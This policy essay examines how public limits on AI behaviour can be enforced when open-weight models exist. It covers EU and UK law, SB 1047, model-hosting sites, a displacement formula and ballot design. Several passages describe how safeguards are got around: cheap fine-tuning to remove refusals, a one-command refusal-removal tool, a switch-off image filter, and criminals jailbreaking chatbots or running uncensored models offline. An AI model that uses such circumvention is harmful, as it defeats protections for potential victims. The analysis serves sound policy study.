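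The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from its documentation and information duties, but not from its duties on copyright and training data. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and let people use, change and redistribute them freely. Llama 3.2's licence restricts use by very large companies, which would disqualify it under the European Commission's guidelines. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or not.

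A voluntary code of practice helps providers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

The guidelines also cover people who change somebody else's model. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists among their subjects the point at which modification or further training may transfer a provider's obligations to another party. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

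C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it trains on. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would become a provider only after training it on about 5 trillion more. Removing the model's refusals might take 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times, for a total of 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of that threshold. If the amount of computing used to train the original model is unknown, the guidelines substitute a third of the general thresholds, which a hobbyist would also fall far short of.

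The high threshold is sensible because thousands of small businesses fine-tune models on their own documents, and requiring each of them to write a developer's technical file would be absurd. The amount of computing used is also a fair proxy for how much more capable a modification makes a model. But it is almost useless for telling whether the modification removed a limit, because that takes very little computing. Even a modifier who passed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, and none of those duties would be to keep the original developer's limits.

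Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

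Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 give the AI Office further powers over AI systems built on these models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists powers to request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. The office has sole charge of a system when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's open-weight model will therefore usually answer to a national regulator, and some countries don't have one yet.

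California's legislature divided the responsibility differently in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model, with a developer's duties. A model fine-tuned below those thresholds would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled.

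The bill would therefore have made the company that published the weights responsible for cheap modifications, while the EU's computing threshold leaves nearly all of them without a responsible provider. Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't foresee everything strangers will do with its work. That is true, but a developer can test its model with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and SB 1047 would have given every covered developer a legal reason to do so. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. His point is even stronger for ordinary limits on AI behavior, because a small, old model is enough to break most of them.

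### Model-sharing sites and payment firms

Many modifiers are anonymous or live abroad, so regulators and campaigners often turn to the sites where modifiers publish their models. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts, and sometimes removes whole models. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained to be extremely toxic. But when a site deletes an uncensored model, other copies usually survive elsewhere.

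Hugging Face has more control over the tools that run on Spaces, its own cloud service. The European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing tools there (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The researchers gave each tool a picture of a woman and the same prompt, "Same pose, same face, but topless." Seven of the nine most popular tools complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Of all the tools AI Forensics audited, only 3 percent had any moderation.

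Stan reports the nonprofit's argument that the EU's ban on undressing apps, then a few months away, would miss the point because the tools need not be apps. The legal text is broader than that. It covers any AI system that somebody puts on the market or into service, so a tool on Spaces could well count. The practical worry is still fair, because the person who set up the tool may be an unpaid volunteer whom regulators can't easily find, and the company whose computers run it may not legally be its provider.

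Since the requests pass through Hugging Face's computers, the company could require a filter on every image tool or switch off those that fail a test like AI Forensics'. Someone with enough skill could still download the model and run it at home, but people could no longer make a fake nude of a colleague by typing six words into a web page.

Pressure from payment firms probably led Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, to ban models and images of real, identifiable people in May 2025. Users had uploaded thousands of small add-on models, each trained on photographs of one real person, that make an image generator reproduce that person's face and body. Campaigners had objected to such models for years before the ban, which Civitai linked to the requirements of its prospective payment partners. In the same month, its card processor stopped working with it over AI-generated sexual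 material more generally.

The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of the displaced models to Hugging Face. Payment firms have less influence over sites that give models away and make their money from something else. A site that loses its card processor can also try cryptocurrency.

Another objection to relying on payment firms is that nobody elected them. They can cut off a site without proving that anyone broke a law, and they may drop lawful erotica along with abusive images because both are bad for their reputation. If a panel voted to allow erotica for consenting adults, as many of OpenAI's survey participants wanted, a card company could in effect overrule it.

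### The EU's ban on tools

Laws can also apply to the image, or the tool that made it, regardless of the model used. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video or audio that depict, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets separate conditions for the makers and users of AI systems.

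- Someone who places a system on the market, or puts it into service, breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- They also break it if the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A user, whom the Act calls a deployer, breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

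This could affect open-weight developers a good deal, because the Act's general exemption for open-source AI systems does not extend to prohibited practices. Of the suitable safeguards listed as examples in the Act's preamble, open-weight developers can count on only data cleaning and refusal training, which stay with the weights. Filters on prompts and images, usage restrictions and abuse detection all depend on whoever runs the model. The preamble also calls for corrective measures when people get around the safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". In practice, developers of downloadable systems will have to do most of their work on safeguards before release.

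Much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification, a phrase that Article 5, which contains the ban, doesn't define. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, came with a filter for explicit images that users could turn off by changing a line or two of code, which is surely not significant. Retraining a model on new images looks more significant. But a tool already exists that removes language models' refusals with one command. If someone builds an equally simple tool for image models, a modification that once took expertise will take none, and a developer's safeguards may become inadequate even though the developer has changed nothing. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

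It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights uploaded without any other software. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act's preamble treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. A file of weights that does nothing until someone loads it into other software may therefore not count as a system, though a web page that undresses people in photos plainly does.

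People who use these tools at home are mostly outside the ban as well. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate on a home computer is therefore probably not a deployer, and the case falls under the member state's criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such images and then spread them to the public when this is likely to cause serious harm.

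The ban excludes cartoonish depictions and images that leave intimate parts covered. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that the law followed outrage over images from Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, including fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban would apparently still allow an ordinary bikini picture of that kind.

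National authorities and the AI Office enforce these rules. Individuals and organizations can complain to them or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The Brussels Times doesn't mention Hugging Face among those asked.

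Enforcement of the ban started slowly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. UA.News also reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators, 15 months after the deadline, and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. The website count can't show whether the ban will work, since no regulator could have finished a case by then. If the same nine sites were still up in a year, that would be stronger evidence that it isn't working.

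### The British and American laws

Britain has made it an offence to supply tools that create or share fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on October 15, 2026, explains the new offences to police. "Purported" means that the image only appears to be real. The guidance is non-statutory, so it is not itself law.

For child abuse images, the UK government went further in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating such images, with up to five years in prison. Because it includes possession, it could apply to a private copy on someone's computer, which almost no other rule in this field does. But a general image model that a criminal misuses is not "made or adapted" for abuse, so the bill would not cover its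 developer. The EU's test of foreseeable results covers more general tools, though it punishes less of what people do in private.

Another British law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, made it an offence to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence is defined by the image, so it applies whether the offender used a hosted app or a private copy of a model.

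In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. This includes a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. For images of adults, prosecutors generally also have to show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

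The Act also requires platforms that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement. The Act doesn't forbid making the image or distributing the tool, so Americans may download an undressing model without violating it. The Act's advantage is that it relies on the victim, who has a strong reason to report the image and doesn't need to know anything about AI to do so.

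### One bound through all four layers

Suppose a public panel votes for the rule "no sexual images of real people without consent". Several legislatures have already enacted similar rules, so this one gets more help from the law than most public limits would. The table covers five ways somebody might break it.

| What somebody does | License | Rules for modifiers and toolmakers | Sites and hosts | Laws on users |
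|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells an undressing app | May forbid it, but the developer has to sue | Banned in the EU, and an offence in the UK | App stores and payment firms can cut it off | Can catch customers who publish the images |
| Runs a general image editor that undresses people on request | May forbid it | Banned in the EU if safeguards are inadequate | The host can add a filter or switch it off | Can catch users who publish the images |
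| Uploads an image model retrained to produce nudity | May forbid it | Too little computing to count as a provider of a new model, and the EU ban may not cover bare weights | The site can delete it, but copies survive | Nothing to prosecute until someone makes an image |
| Makes an image at home and posts it | Possibly a breach, which hardly matters by then | Miss the user, though they may reach whoever supplied the tool | US platforms must remove it on request | A crime in the US if it meets the Act's conditions; British law covers making it |
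| Makes an image at home and keeps it | Possibly a breach, but nobody sees it | Miss it | Miss it | An offence in Britain that is hard to detect, and outside the US Act |

Licenses add very little protection. Even when a license forbids the images, the developer has to find the offender and pay for a lawsuit to enforce it. The victim, who cares most, is not a party to the contract.

The rules on toolmakers and hosts do more to limit abuse because they make it less convenient. Most people who would use an undressing website are probably unable or unwilling to install and retrain an image model. If so, many of them would not switch to other tools when the easy ones closed, and even a ban with many gaps could prevent many images. Nobody seems to have measured how many would switch. Civitai's experience shows that modifiers move quickly to other hosts, since an enthusiast can upload a model elsewhere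 in a few minutes, but it doesn't show that their audience followed.

Consent is hard to verify at every layer. A filter can recognize nudity quite well but can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed to it. The EU expects tools intended for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and prove consent. A general image editor can refuse to undress anyone, but this also blocks some people who want to alter pictures of themselves. When someone runs a private copy of a model, the question of consent comes up only afterwards, when the person in the picture can tell the police that they never agreed.

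A legislature can do least about the case in the last row of the table. An image that stays on one person's computer may never be discovered unless the police seize the machine for another reason. Detecting more of these images would mean searching private devices, which would expose many innocent people to surveillance. Many people would reject that even as a way to enforce a rule they strongly support.

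### Which bounds the law can carry past a hosted service

Laws on intimate images work reasonably well without controlling the model because a breach produces an image of a particular person, who can recognize it and complain. Fraud, threats and defamation are similar. A public rule against using AI to impersonate someone's bank could put offenders at risk of punishment even if they all ran private models, because the law would punish the fraud largely regardless of which software wrote the email.

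Child sexual abuse material is a partial exception, since British law also punishes possession of synthetic images in which no real child appears. Legislators can do this because they treat the material itself as contraband, and nearly everyone agrees with them. No comparable agreement exists about most of the content that chatbots refuse to produce.

Punishment after a biological attack is not enough, because prosecuting a surviving attacker would do little to make up for an epidemic. For biological weapons, a limit on an AI model works only if it takes effect before the model is released.

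The rule about discriminatory hiring is partly enforceable. If the manager publishes an advertisement for men only, or turns down a better-qualified woman because she is a woman, employment law applies whatever model gave the advice. A rejected applicant may sue, and a court may order the company to hand over the conversation as evidence. In the EU, software intended for recruitment will also face the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from December 2027, though a general chatbot that a manager asks for hiring advice may not count as intended for recruitment. The law can't enforce the part of the panel's rule about the answer itself, such as the warning about legal risks. If the manager ignores the bad advice, nobody is harmed and nobody else would know about it.

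Rules about tone are harder to enforce after release. If a panel decides that chatbots should be polite, or should not flatter their users, a company can train its hosted model to comply. But when someone runs a private copy, only that user sees a breach, and they probably wanted it. The same is true of erotica about fictional adults, which the EU's ban does not cover because it depicts no identifiable person.

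A politically slanted answer may harm the public, but no individual could bring a complaint about it. People also disagree about what a balanced answer would be, and a court that had to decide would be ruling on political speech. The EU defended its ban on intimate images as a justified interference with freedom of expression partly because the ban was narrow, covering only realistic images of identifiable people. A law against slanted chatbots could not be narrow in that way. A legislature might still require large hosted services to publish tests of their political slant, but it could hardly stop a party activist from retraining a model at home to agree with the party.

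## Deciding what to put to the vote when a limit holds only in part

A limit that holds on hosted services but fails on private copies may still be worth having. That depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks, so voters need at least a rough idea of both. If the ballot splits the subject into separate yes-or-no questions, the combined answers can produce a policy that almost every voter dislikes.

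### Estimating what a bound prevents

The number of harmful attempts that a bound prevents in a given period is roughly

prevented = N × r × b × (1 − d)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *r* is the bound's reach, *b* is the share of attempts that it blocks where it applies, and *d* is displacement, the share of blocked attempts that then succeed on a model without the bound.

Nobody has good figures for all four quantities on any real limit, so the numbers in the table are assumptions. There are 1,000 harmful attempts, 800 of them on hosted services that apply the limit. Those services block 90 percent of the 800 and wrongly refuse 2,000 legitimate requests.

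| | 30% displacement | 90% displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on services with the bound | 800 | 800 |
| Blocked | 720 | 720 |
| Blocked, but then succeed elsewhere | 216 | 648 |
| Prevented | 504 | 72 |
| Legitimate requests refused for each attempt prevented | About 4 | About 28 |

The two columns differ only in displacement, yet the bound prevents seven times as much harm in the first as in the second. Many people would accept four needless refusals to stop one fraud, but fewer would accept 28. If the bound concerned biological weapons, people might reasonably accept thousands.

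A panel doesn't need to guess displacement to use this. It can decide the highest number of needless refusals, *k*, that it would accept for each attempt prevented. If *L* is the number of legitimate requests refused, the bound meets that standard when

d < 1 − L ÷ (k × N × r × b)

With *k* set at 10 and the other numbers as above, displacement has to be below about 72 percent. Choosing *k* is a value judgment that members of the public can make as well as anyone, while estimating *d* is a job for researchers. Keeping the two separate also lets researchers update *d* without the panel having to meet again.

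It is easy to overstate *b*. A company may report that its model refuses 90 percent of forbidden requests, but the model has not stopped someone who rewords a question until it answers. The figure should count people who gave up or went elsewhere, not refusals.

Companies can also overlook *L*, because a refused user may simply leave, as Hugging Face's staff did when guardrails blocked their investigation of the July break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they moved the work to GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the company's credentials in-house. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run before they need one.

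The refusal delayed Hugging Face, but the company still finished the work. Legitimate users can also move to other models, which complicates the ratios in the table. If they move and succeed at the same rate as people with harmful aims, the bound permanently stops 2.8 legitimate tasks for each harmful one, whether displacement is 30 or 90 percent. Equal rates are unlikely, though. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run a large model, but a student whose chatbot refuses to explain a computer virus may have neither.

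### What is known about displacement

Casper and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to track how open-weight models spread and how people use them. A host sees that a user has stopped asking, and can't see whether that person gave up or downloaded something. It helps to split displacement into two parts:

d = m × q

Here *m* is the share of blocked people who try another model, and *q* is the share of those who succeed with it. If 60 percent try and half of them succeed, displacement is 30 percent. A rule can therefore work even when most people try to get around it, if the alternatives are bad enough.

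The most useful evidence comes from cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines 97,895 underground forum threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analyzed about 3,200 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 others. In the early threads, users often jailbroke the mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they grew frustrated, because new methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

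Some users then shared jailbreaks for open-weight models that they ran offline. Those jailbreaks keep working because developers can't patch private copies. But the models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and were "of generally far lower quality and utility". Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails have made it harder for novices to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. This finding is more persuasive because their paper is otherwise quite critical of the AI industry's claims.

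The forums also carried advertisements for chatbots made for criminals, such as WormGPT. Most replies asked for free access or complained that the code didn't work. When the makers of one product shut it down, people who claimed to be its developers wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could have got the same results with a free model.

In terms of the formula, *m* was considerable on these forums and *q* was low, but this evidence has several weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues read what people posted and didn't count how many blocked users moved or succeeded. People with a working method may keep quiet about it, although sellers of criminal tools would have good reason to advertise one. The study covers underground forums and leaves out organized crime groups and governments. Most of the evidence also predates the open-weight models of 2026, which are much better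 at writing code.

Beginners on the forums could also do without AI by copying ready-made scripts, which many found more useful than a chatbot. A bound can therefore prevent someone from using AI for a crime without preventing the crime, and the formula will then make the bound look better than it is.

Download figures for uncensored models are a poor guide to how many people turn to them to escape a limit. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 25 such models on Hugging Face with more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation. Many of the people who downloaded it probably just wanted something to build on. Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that concerned uncensored models.

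Their evidence on erotica is different. They describe Muah.AI, a role-play service that runs on two renamed open-weight models and has more than 14,000 active users, according to its community page. Many of its customers pay at least $19.99 a month. If a mainstream chatbot refuses to write erotica, its users can find a satisfactory substitute without installing anything, so *q* is probably close to 1.

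Displacement also depends on who is asking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and the concern is with highly motivated people. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that the largest open-weight models take money and expertise to run and fine-tune, so misuse of them is concentrated among people with resources. An average across all users would hide this difference, because a limit on help with weapons might stop nine in ten curious teenagers but hardly any of the people it was meant to stop.

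### What piracy blocking suggests

Nobody has yet measured displacement from AI limits with a proper comparison group, but economists have done so for blocks on websites that offer pirated films. In both cases, the material stays online and the restriction only makes it harder to reach.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. Courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so the study compared people by how much they had used the blocked sites beforehand. If a block had an effect, heavy users should have changed their habits more than light users.

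Blocking The Pirate Bay alone achieved little, because its users went to other pirate sites or got around the block with services that disguise a computer's location. The two larger rounds reduced piracy overall, and the affected users visited paid streaming sites 7 to 12 percent more. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 53 has to search for an unfamiliar one and risk malicious software.

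Earlier research on action against a single site had mixed results. Two studies found that shutting down Megaupload, which stored the pirated files itself, increased sales of blockbuster films. But after the authorities closed a popular German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere, several new sites replaced it. The British blocks also left the films online, and the group's results suggest that in such cases the effect depends on how many sites are blocked at once.

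The film industry has an interest in these findings. In the earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) acknowledge that their research center at Carnegie Mellon University received gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* puts the gift at $1 million annually in recent years. Danaher told the site that the center guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds, and the 2012 result was not what the industry wanted.

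If AI users behave similarly, reach and displacement are connected. A bound that one company adopts alone resembles the block on The Pirate Bay. When most large hosts adopt it together, reach rises and displacement should fall, because a refused user has to look further. In an invented example, a bound with a reach of 40 percent and displacement of 80 percent prevents 72 of 1,000 attempts (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2). If doubling its reach to 80 percent also halves displacement to 40 percent, it prevents 432. A second or third host may therefore prevent more attempts than the first.

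Two differences between piracy and AI misuse suggest that displacement will be higher for AI and will grow as more people install uncensored models. A film fan who gives up on piracy can pay a few dollars for the same film, but a person who wants a forged bank email has no legal substitute. Pirates also have to keep finding new sites as courts block old ones, whereas a person who installs an uncensored model has to learn how only once and can keep it for years. The 7 to 12 percent is a change in visits to legal sites, so it can't be used as the displacement rate in the formula either.

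A host could run a similar study by introducing a limit in some countries before others and comparing the people who had most often made the requests it covers with those who rarely had. A panel of volunteers could let researchers see which AI services and programs they use, which would show where they took refused requests. People who want to commit crimes are unlikely to volunteer, so the panel would work better for erotica or hiring advice than for malware.

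Until somebody does this, organizers should show voters a low and a high estimate. The high estimate should be very high for erotica and other requests that old models handle well. It can be lower for code that only the newest models can write, but should rise as open-weight models catch up.

### Why separate votes go wrong

Imagine five people voting on two measures against a dangerous ability that no published model yet has. The first is a strict bound on hosted services. The second is a restriction on releasing the weights of models with that ability. Together they allow four outcomes, which the voters rank like this:

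| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters | Both measures | Neither | Release restriction only | Hosted bound only |
| Two other voters | Neither | Release restriction only | Both measures | Hosted bound only |
| The fifth voter | Hosted bound only | Neither | Both measures | Release restriction only |

The voters in the top row think that a limit on hosted services alone would annoy honest users while everyone else downloads a model. Those in the middle row dislike restrictions and use hosted services every day, but if their chatbot must refuse them, they want the refusals to do some good. The fifth voter wants popular services to be safe and open research to be unrestricted.

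If the organizers hold two separate votes and everyone votes according to their first choice, the hosted bound passes 3 to 2 and the release restriction fails 2 to 3, so only the hosted bound is adopted. Four of the five voters consider this the worst possible outcome, and it would lose 4 to 1 against any of the other three outcomes.

The problem arises even though the votes were honest and correctly counted, because the voters' preferences are non-separable, meaning that what they want on one question depends on the answer to the other. The two voters in the top row want a hosted bound only if release is restricted. The two in the middle row want release restricted only if there is a hosted bound. Neither ballot let voters express these conditions.

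A Condorcet loser is an option that loses to every alternative in a head-to-head vote. In *A Problem with Referendums*, Lacy and Niou (2000) showed that majority votes on separate questions can select a Condorcet loser when preferences are non-separable, and they reported such a case from an internet vote. Separate votes can even select a result that every voter ranks last.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) examines a related problem, in which few or no people voted for the winning combination. One of its examples, with five voters and two offices, has the same pattern of votes as the table above. Each winning candidate has a 3 to 2 majority, but the two together come third out of four when the votes are counted by pair. With three offices and 13 voters, the winning combination can be the only one that nobody chose.

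Brams and colleagues also found a real case, in which about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County decided 28 propositions in 1990. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions have more than 268 million possible combinations of answers, so over 99 percent of them must have received no votes. Brams and colleagues stress that an unpopular combination isn't necessarily bad, since it may be everybody's second choice. The five-voter result is worse because the voters actively dislike it.

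Because of displacement, a voter's preference on one AI limit is especially likely to depend on the outcome of another vote. If a release restriction could cut displacement from 90 percent to 30, the hosted bound in the earlier table would be worth seven times as much with the restriction as without it, and a sensible voter might support the bound only if the restriction were also in place. Concern about total cost can also link questions. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that voters with this concern have non-separable preferences in all but the most extreme cases. Similarly, someone might accept needless refusals on one subject but not on five.

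The earlier public processes mostly asked about one thing at a time. Group-aware consensus, which Anthropic's experiment used, protects minorities but doesn't solve this problem, because it scores each statement separately. With the five voters, it would reject each measure, since a whole group opposes it. Here, "neither" happens to beat every alternative. But if the fifth voter's second choice were "both measures", a majority would prefer that to "neither", and the method would still reject each measure.

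### Ballots for linked questions

Separate votes are popular, and according to *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue*, they require little communication from voters and make the winner easy to compute. They also work well when the questions are unrelated, so organizers should first find out which questions are linked. In a pilot survey, they can ask a few dozen people whether their answer to one question would change if another went the other way. A rule on malware is probably linked to a decision about who may download the model, but probably not to a rule on insults.

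For the linked questions, there are four remedies.

People can **vote directly on packages**, with a ballot that lists "both", "neither", "hosted bound only" and "release restriction only". If each voter picks only one, the example ends in a tie, with two votes each for "both" and "neither" and one for "hosted bound only", so voters need to express more than a first choice. Brams and colleagues discuss approval voting, in which people mark every package they can accept, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, "neither" scores 12, "both" 9, "release restriction only" 6 and "hosted bound only" 3.

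The counting rule can still matter. If the fifth voter's second choice were "both", a majority would prefer it to "neither", but the Borda count would still pick "neither", by 11 points to 10. Each added question also doubles the number of packages. Two questions make four, five make 32 and ten make 1,024, which nobody will rank. Beyond about three linked questions, someone has to draw up a shortlist, and that person gains a lot of influence over the result.

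In **sequential voting**, the organizers hold one vote and announce the result before holding the next. If the hosted bound comes first and everyone votes for their first choice, it passes 3 to 2. That leaves only "both" and "hosted bound only", and the release restriction passes 4 to 1. Lacy and Niou show that voting in sequence always avoids a Condorcet loser, because the last vote is between two complete outcomes and a Condorcet loser would lose it.

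The weakness of voting in sequence is that the order can decide the result. If the release restriction comes first, it fails 3 to 2, and the hosted bound then fails 4 to 1. Whoever sets the agenda therefore effectively chooses between both measures and neither. A voter who looks ahead may also vote against their own first choice. When the hosted bound comes first, the fifth voter supports it and gets both measures, their third choice. Opposing it would have led to neither, their second choice. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call the general difficulty a political exposure problem, because the best vote on one question depends on how the others turn out. Voting in sequence also takes longer, and some participants will drop out between rounds.

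**The survey asks conditional questions.** It asks each person about each measure twice, once for each possible answer to the other question. The five voters would answer as follows.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want the hosted bound if release is restricted? | 3 | 2 |
| Do you want the hosted bound if release is not restricted? | 1 | 4 |
| Do you want release restricted if there is a hosted bound? | 4 | 1 |
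| Do you want release restricted if there is no hosted bound? | 0 | 5 |

These answers show that a majority wants the two measures together or not at all. When then asked to choose between both and neither, participants choose neither by 3 to 2. The order of the questions doesn't affect the result, and the answers show organizers why separate votes would have failed. But the number of questions grows quickly, from four for two linked measures to 12 for three and 80 for five, and many participants find hypothetical questions tiring or confusing. Organizers should ask only about the conditions that are likely to change someone's mind.

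The panel on discriminatory hiring doesn't need to vote on releases, since models that will help the manager are already available. It does need to vote separately on whether a company should apply the rule if the other large hosts do too, and whether it should apply the rule if it is the only one. Evidence from piracy suggests that a rule applied by only one host will prevent much less, so people may reasonably answer the two questions differently.

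Before the vote, the organizers should explain which services the limit would cover, how many attempts at misuse it might prevent and how many legitimate requests it would block. Voters need this information to compare measures, and providing it takes little effort.

Information about how well a limit works will probably change some votes. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, combined 36 experiments in which researchers told some participants how well a policy works and then asked whether they supported it. Evidence that a policy worked raised support from 50 to 54 percent, while evidence that it didn't lowered support from 50 to 44 percent. Most of the experiments concerned health or the environment, most took place in the United States, and the reviewers rated most of them at high risk of bias. None tested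 limits on AI, so the effect there might be larger or smaller.

A change of six points would not defeat a rule that 80 percent of people support, but it could turn a narrow majority into a minority. A company or campaign that wants the rule therefore has a motive to leave the information out. The organizers also have to choose how to present it. "The rule will cover 80 percent of use" and "the rule may prevent as few as 72 attempts in 1,000" could both be true of the same bound, but the first sounds much better. One safeguard is to let a supporter and an opponent of the rule check the text before anyone votes.

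For the hiring rule, a fair briefing might contain these points:

- The names of the services that have agreed to apply the rule, and the largest ones that haven't.
- A statement that people can avoid the rule by downloading a model, which some will do.
- A low and a high estimate of how many attempts the rule would prevent, out of every 1,000.
- An estimate of how many ordinary questions about hiring it would wrongly refuse.
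- What employment law already forbids, whatever the chatbot does.

The ballot could then ask each person for the highest number of wrongly refused questions they would accept for each attempt prevented. The median answer gives the panel's *k*, which the organizers can apply to whatever the displacement turns out to be. If people can't agree on a number, they could choose between two or three worked cases.

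Lacy and Niou also consider vote-trading, in which people give way on one question in return for support on another. It prevents the worst outcomes, but voters have to know each other's preferences and bargain. They point out that this is easier in legislatures than in referendums, which involve more people but have lower-quality participation. Public decisions about AI limits face the same trade-off. An assembly of 50 people that meets for several weekends can work through linked questions and bargain over them. Respondents to an online survey of 1,000 people can't, though they will represent the population better. Organizers could let an assembly draw up the packages and then ask a larger sample to rank them.

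### When a group writes rules for its own model

People can also use open weights to put a collectively written rule into effect. A group can run an open-weight model on computers it controls and apply limits its members chose, without needing any outside company to agree.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on the 2023 experiment, built a tool for this. As CIP's *Community Models* explains, a group draws up its constitution much as in that experiment, by proposing principles and voting on them. The model then analyzes each question against the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees anything. The group can amend a principle without training a new model.

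CIP tried this with several communities and describes three. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical problems and suggest local solutions before foreign ones. Members of the Second Life Project, who are returning to society after long prison sentences, wanted one that would always recommend talking to a lawyer before a parole officer. Their reason was that therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear, so ordinary advice to be open could put someone at risk. An outside panel of experts would probably have missed this risk.

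All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, but many members then hardly used the models. CIP, which gives no figures, suggests this happened because most people use AI alone and an individual can usually get what they want by instructing ChatGPT. Members also agreed easily that a model should be fair, but struggled to name anything that existing models got wrong. This displacement is harmless, since the members left for a more useful product.

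CIP concludes that collective rules are most useful for systems that an institution runs and individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's tutoring software, a hospital's triage system or a court's case-management tools. The prevention formula supports this conclusion, because a student can't choose which tutor the district uses, so a rule on that tutor covers nearly all the use it was written for. The student can still ask another chatbot at home, but it doesn't grade the homework. A patient can't avoid a triage rule by downloading a different model, because the hospital's model decides who is seen first.

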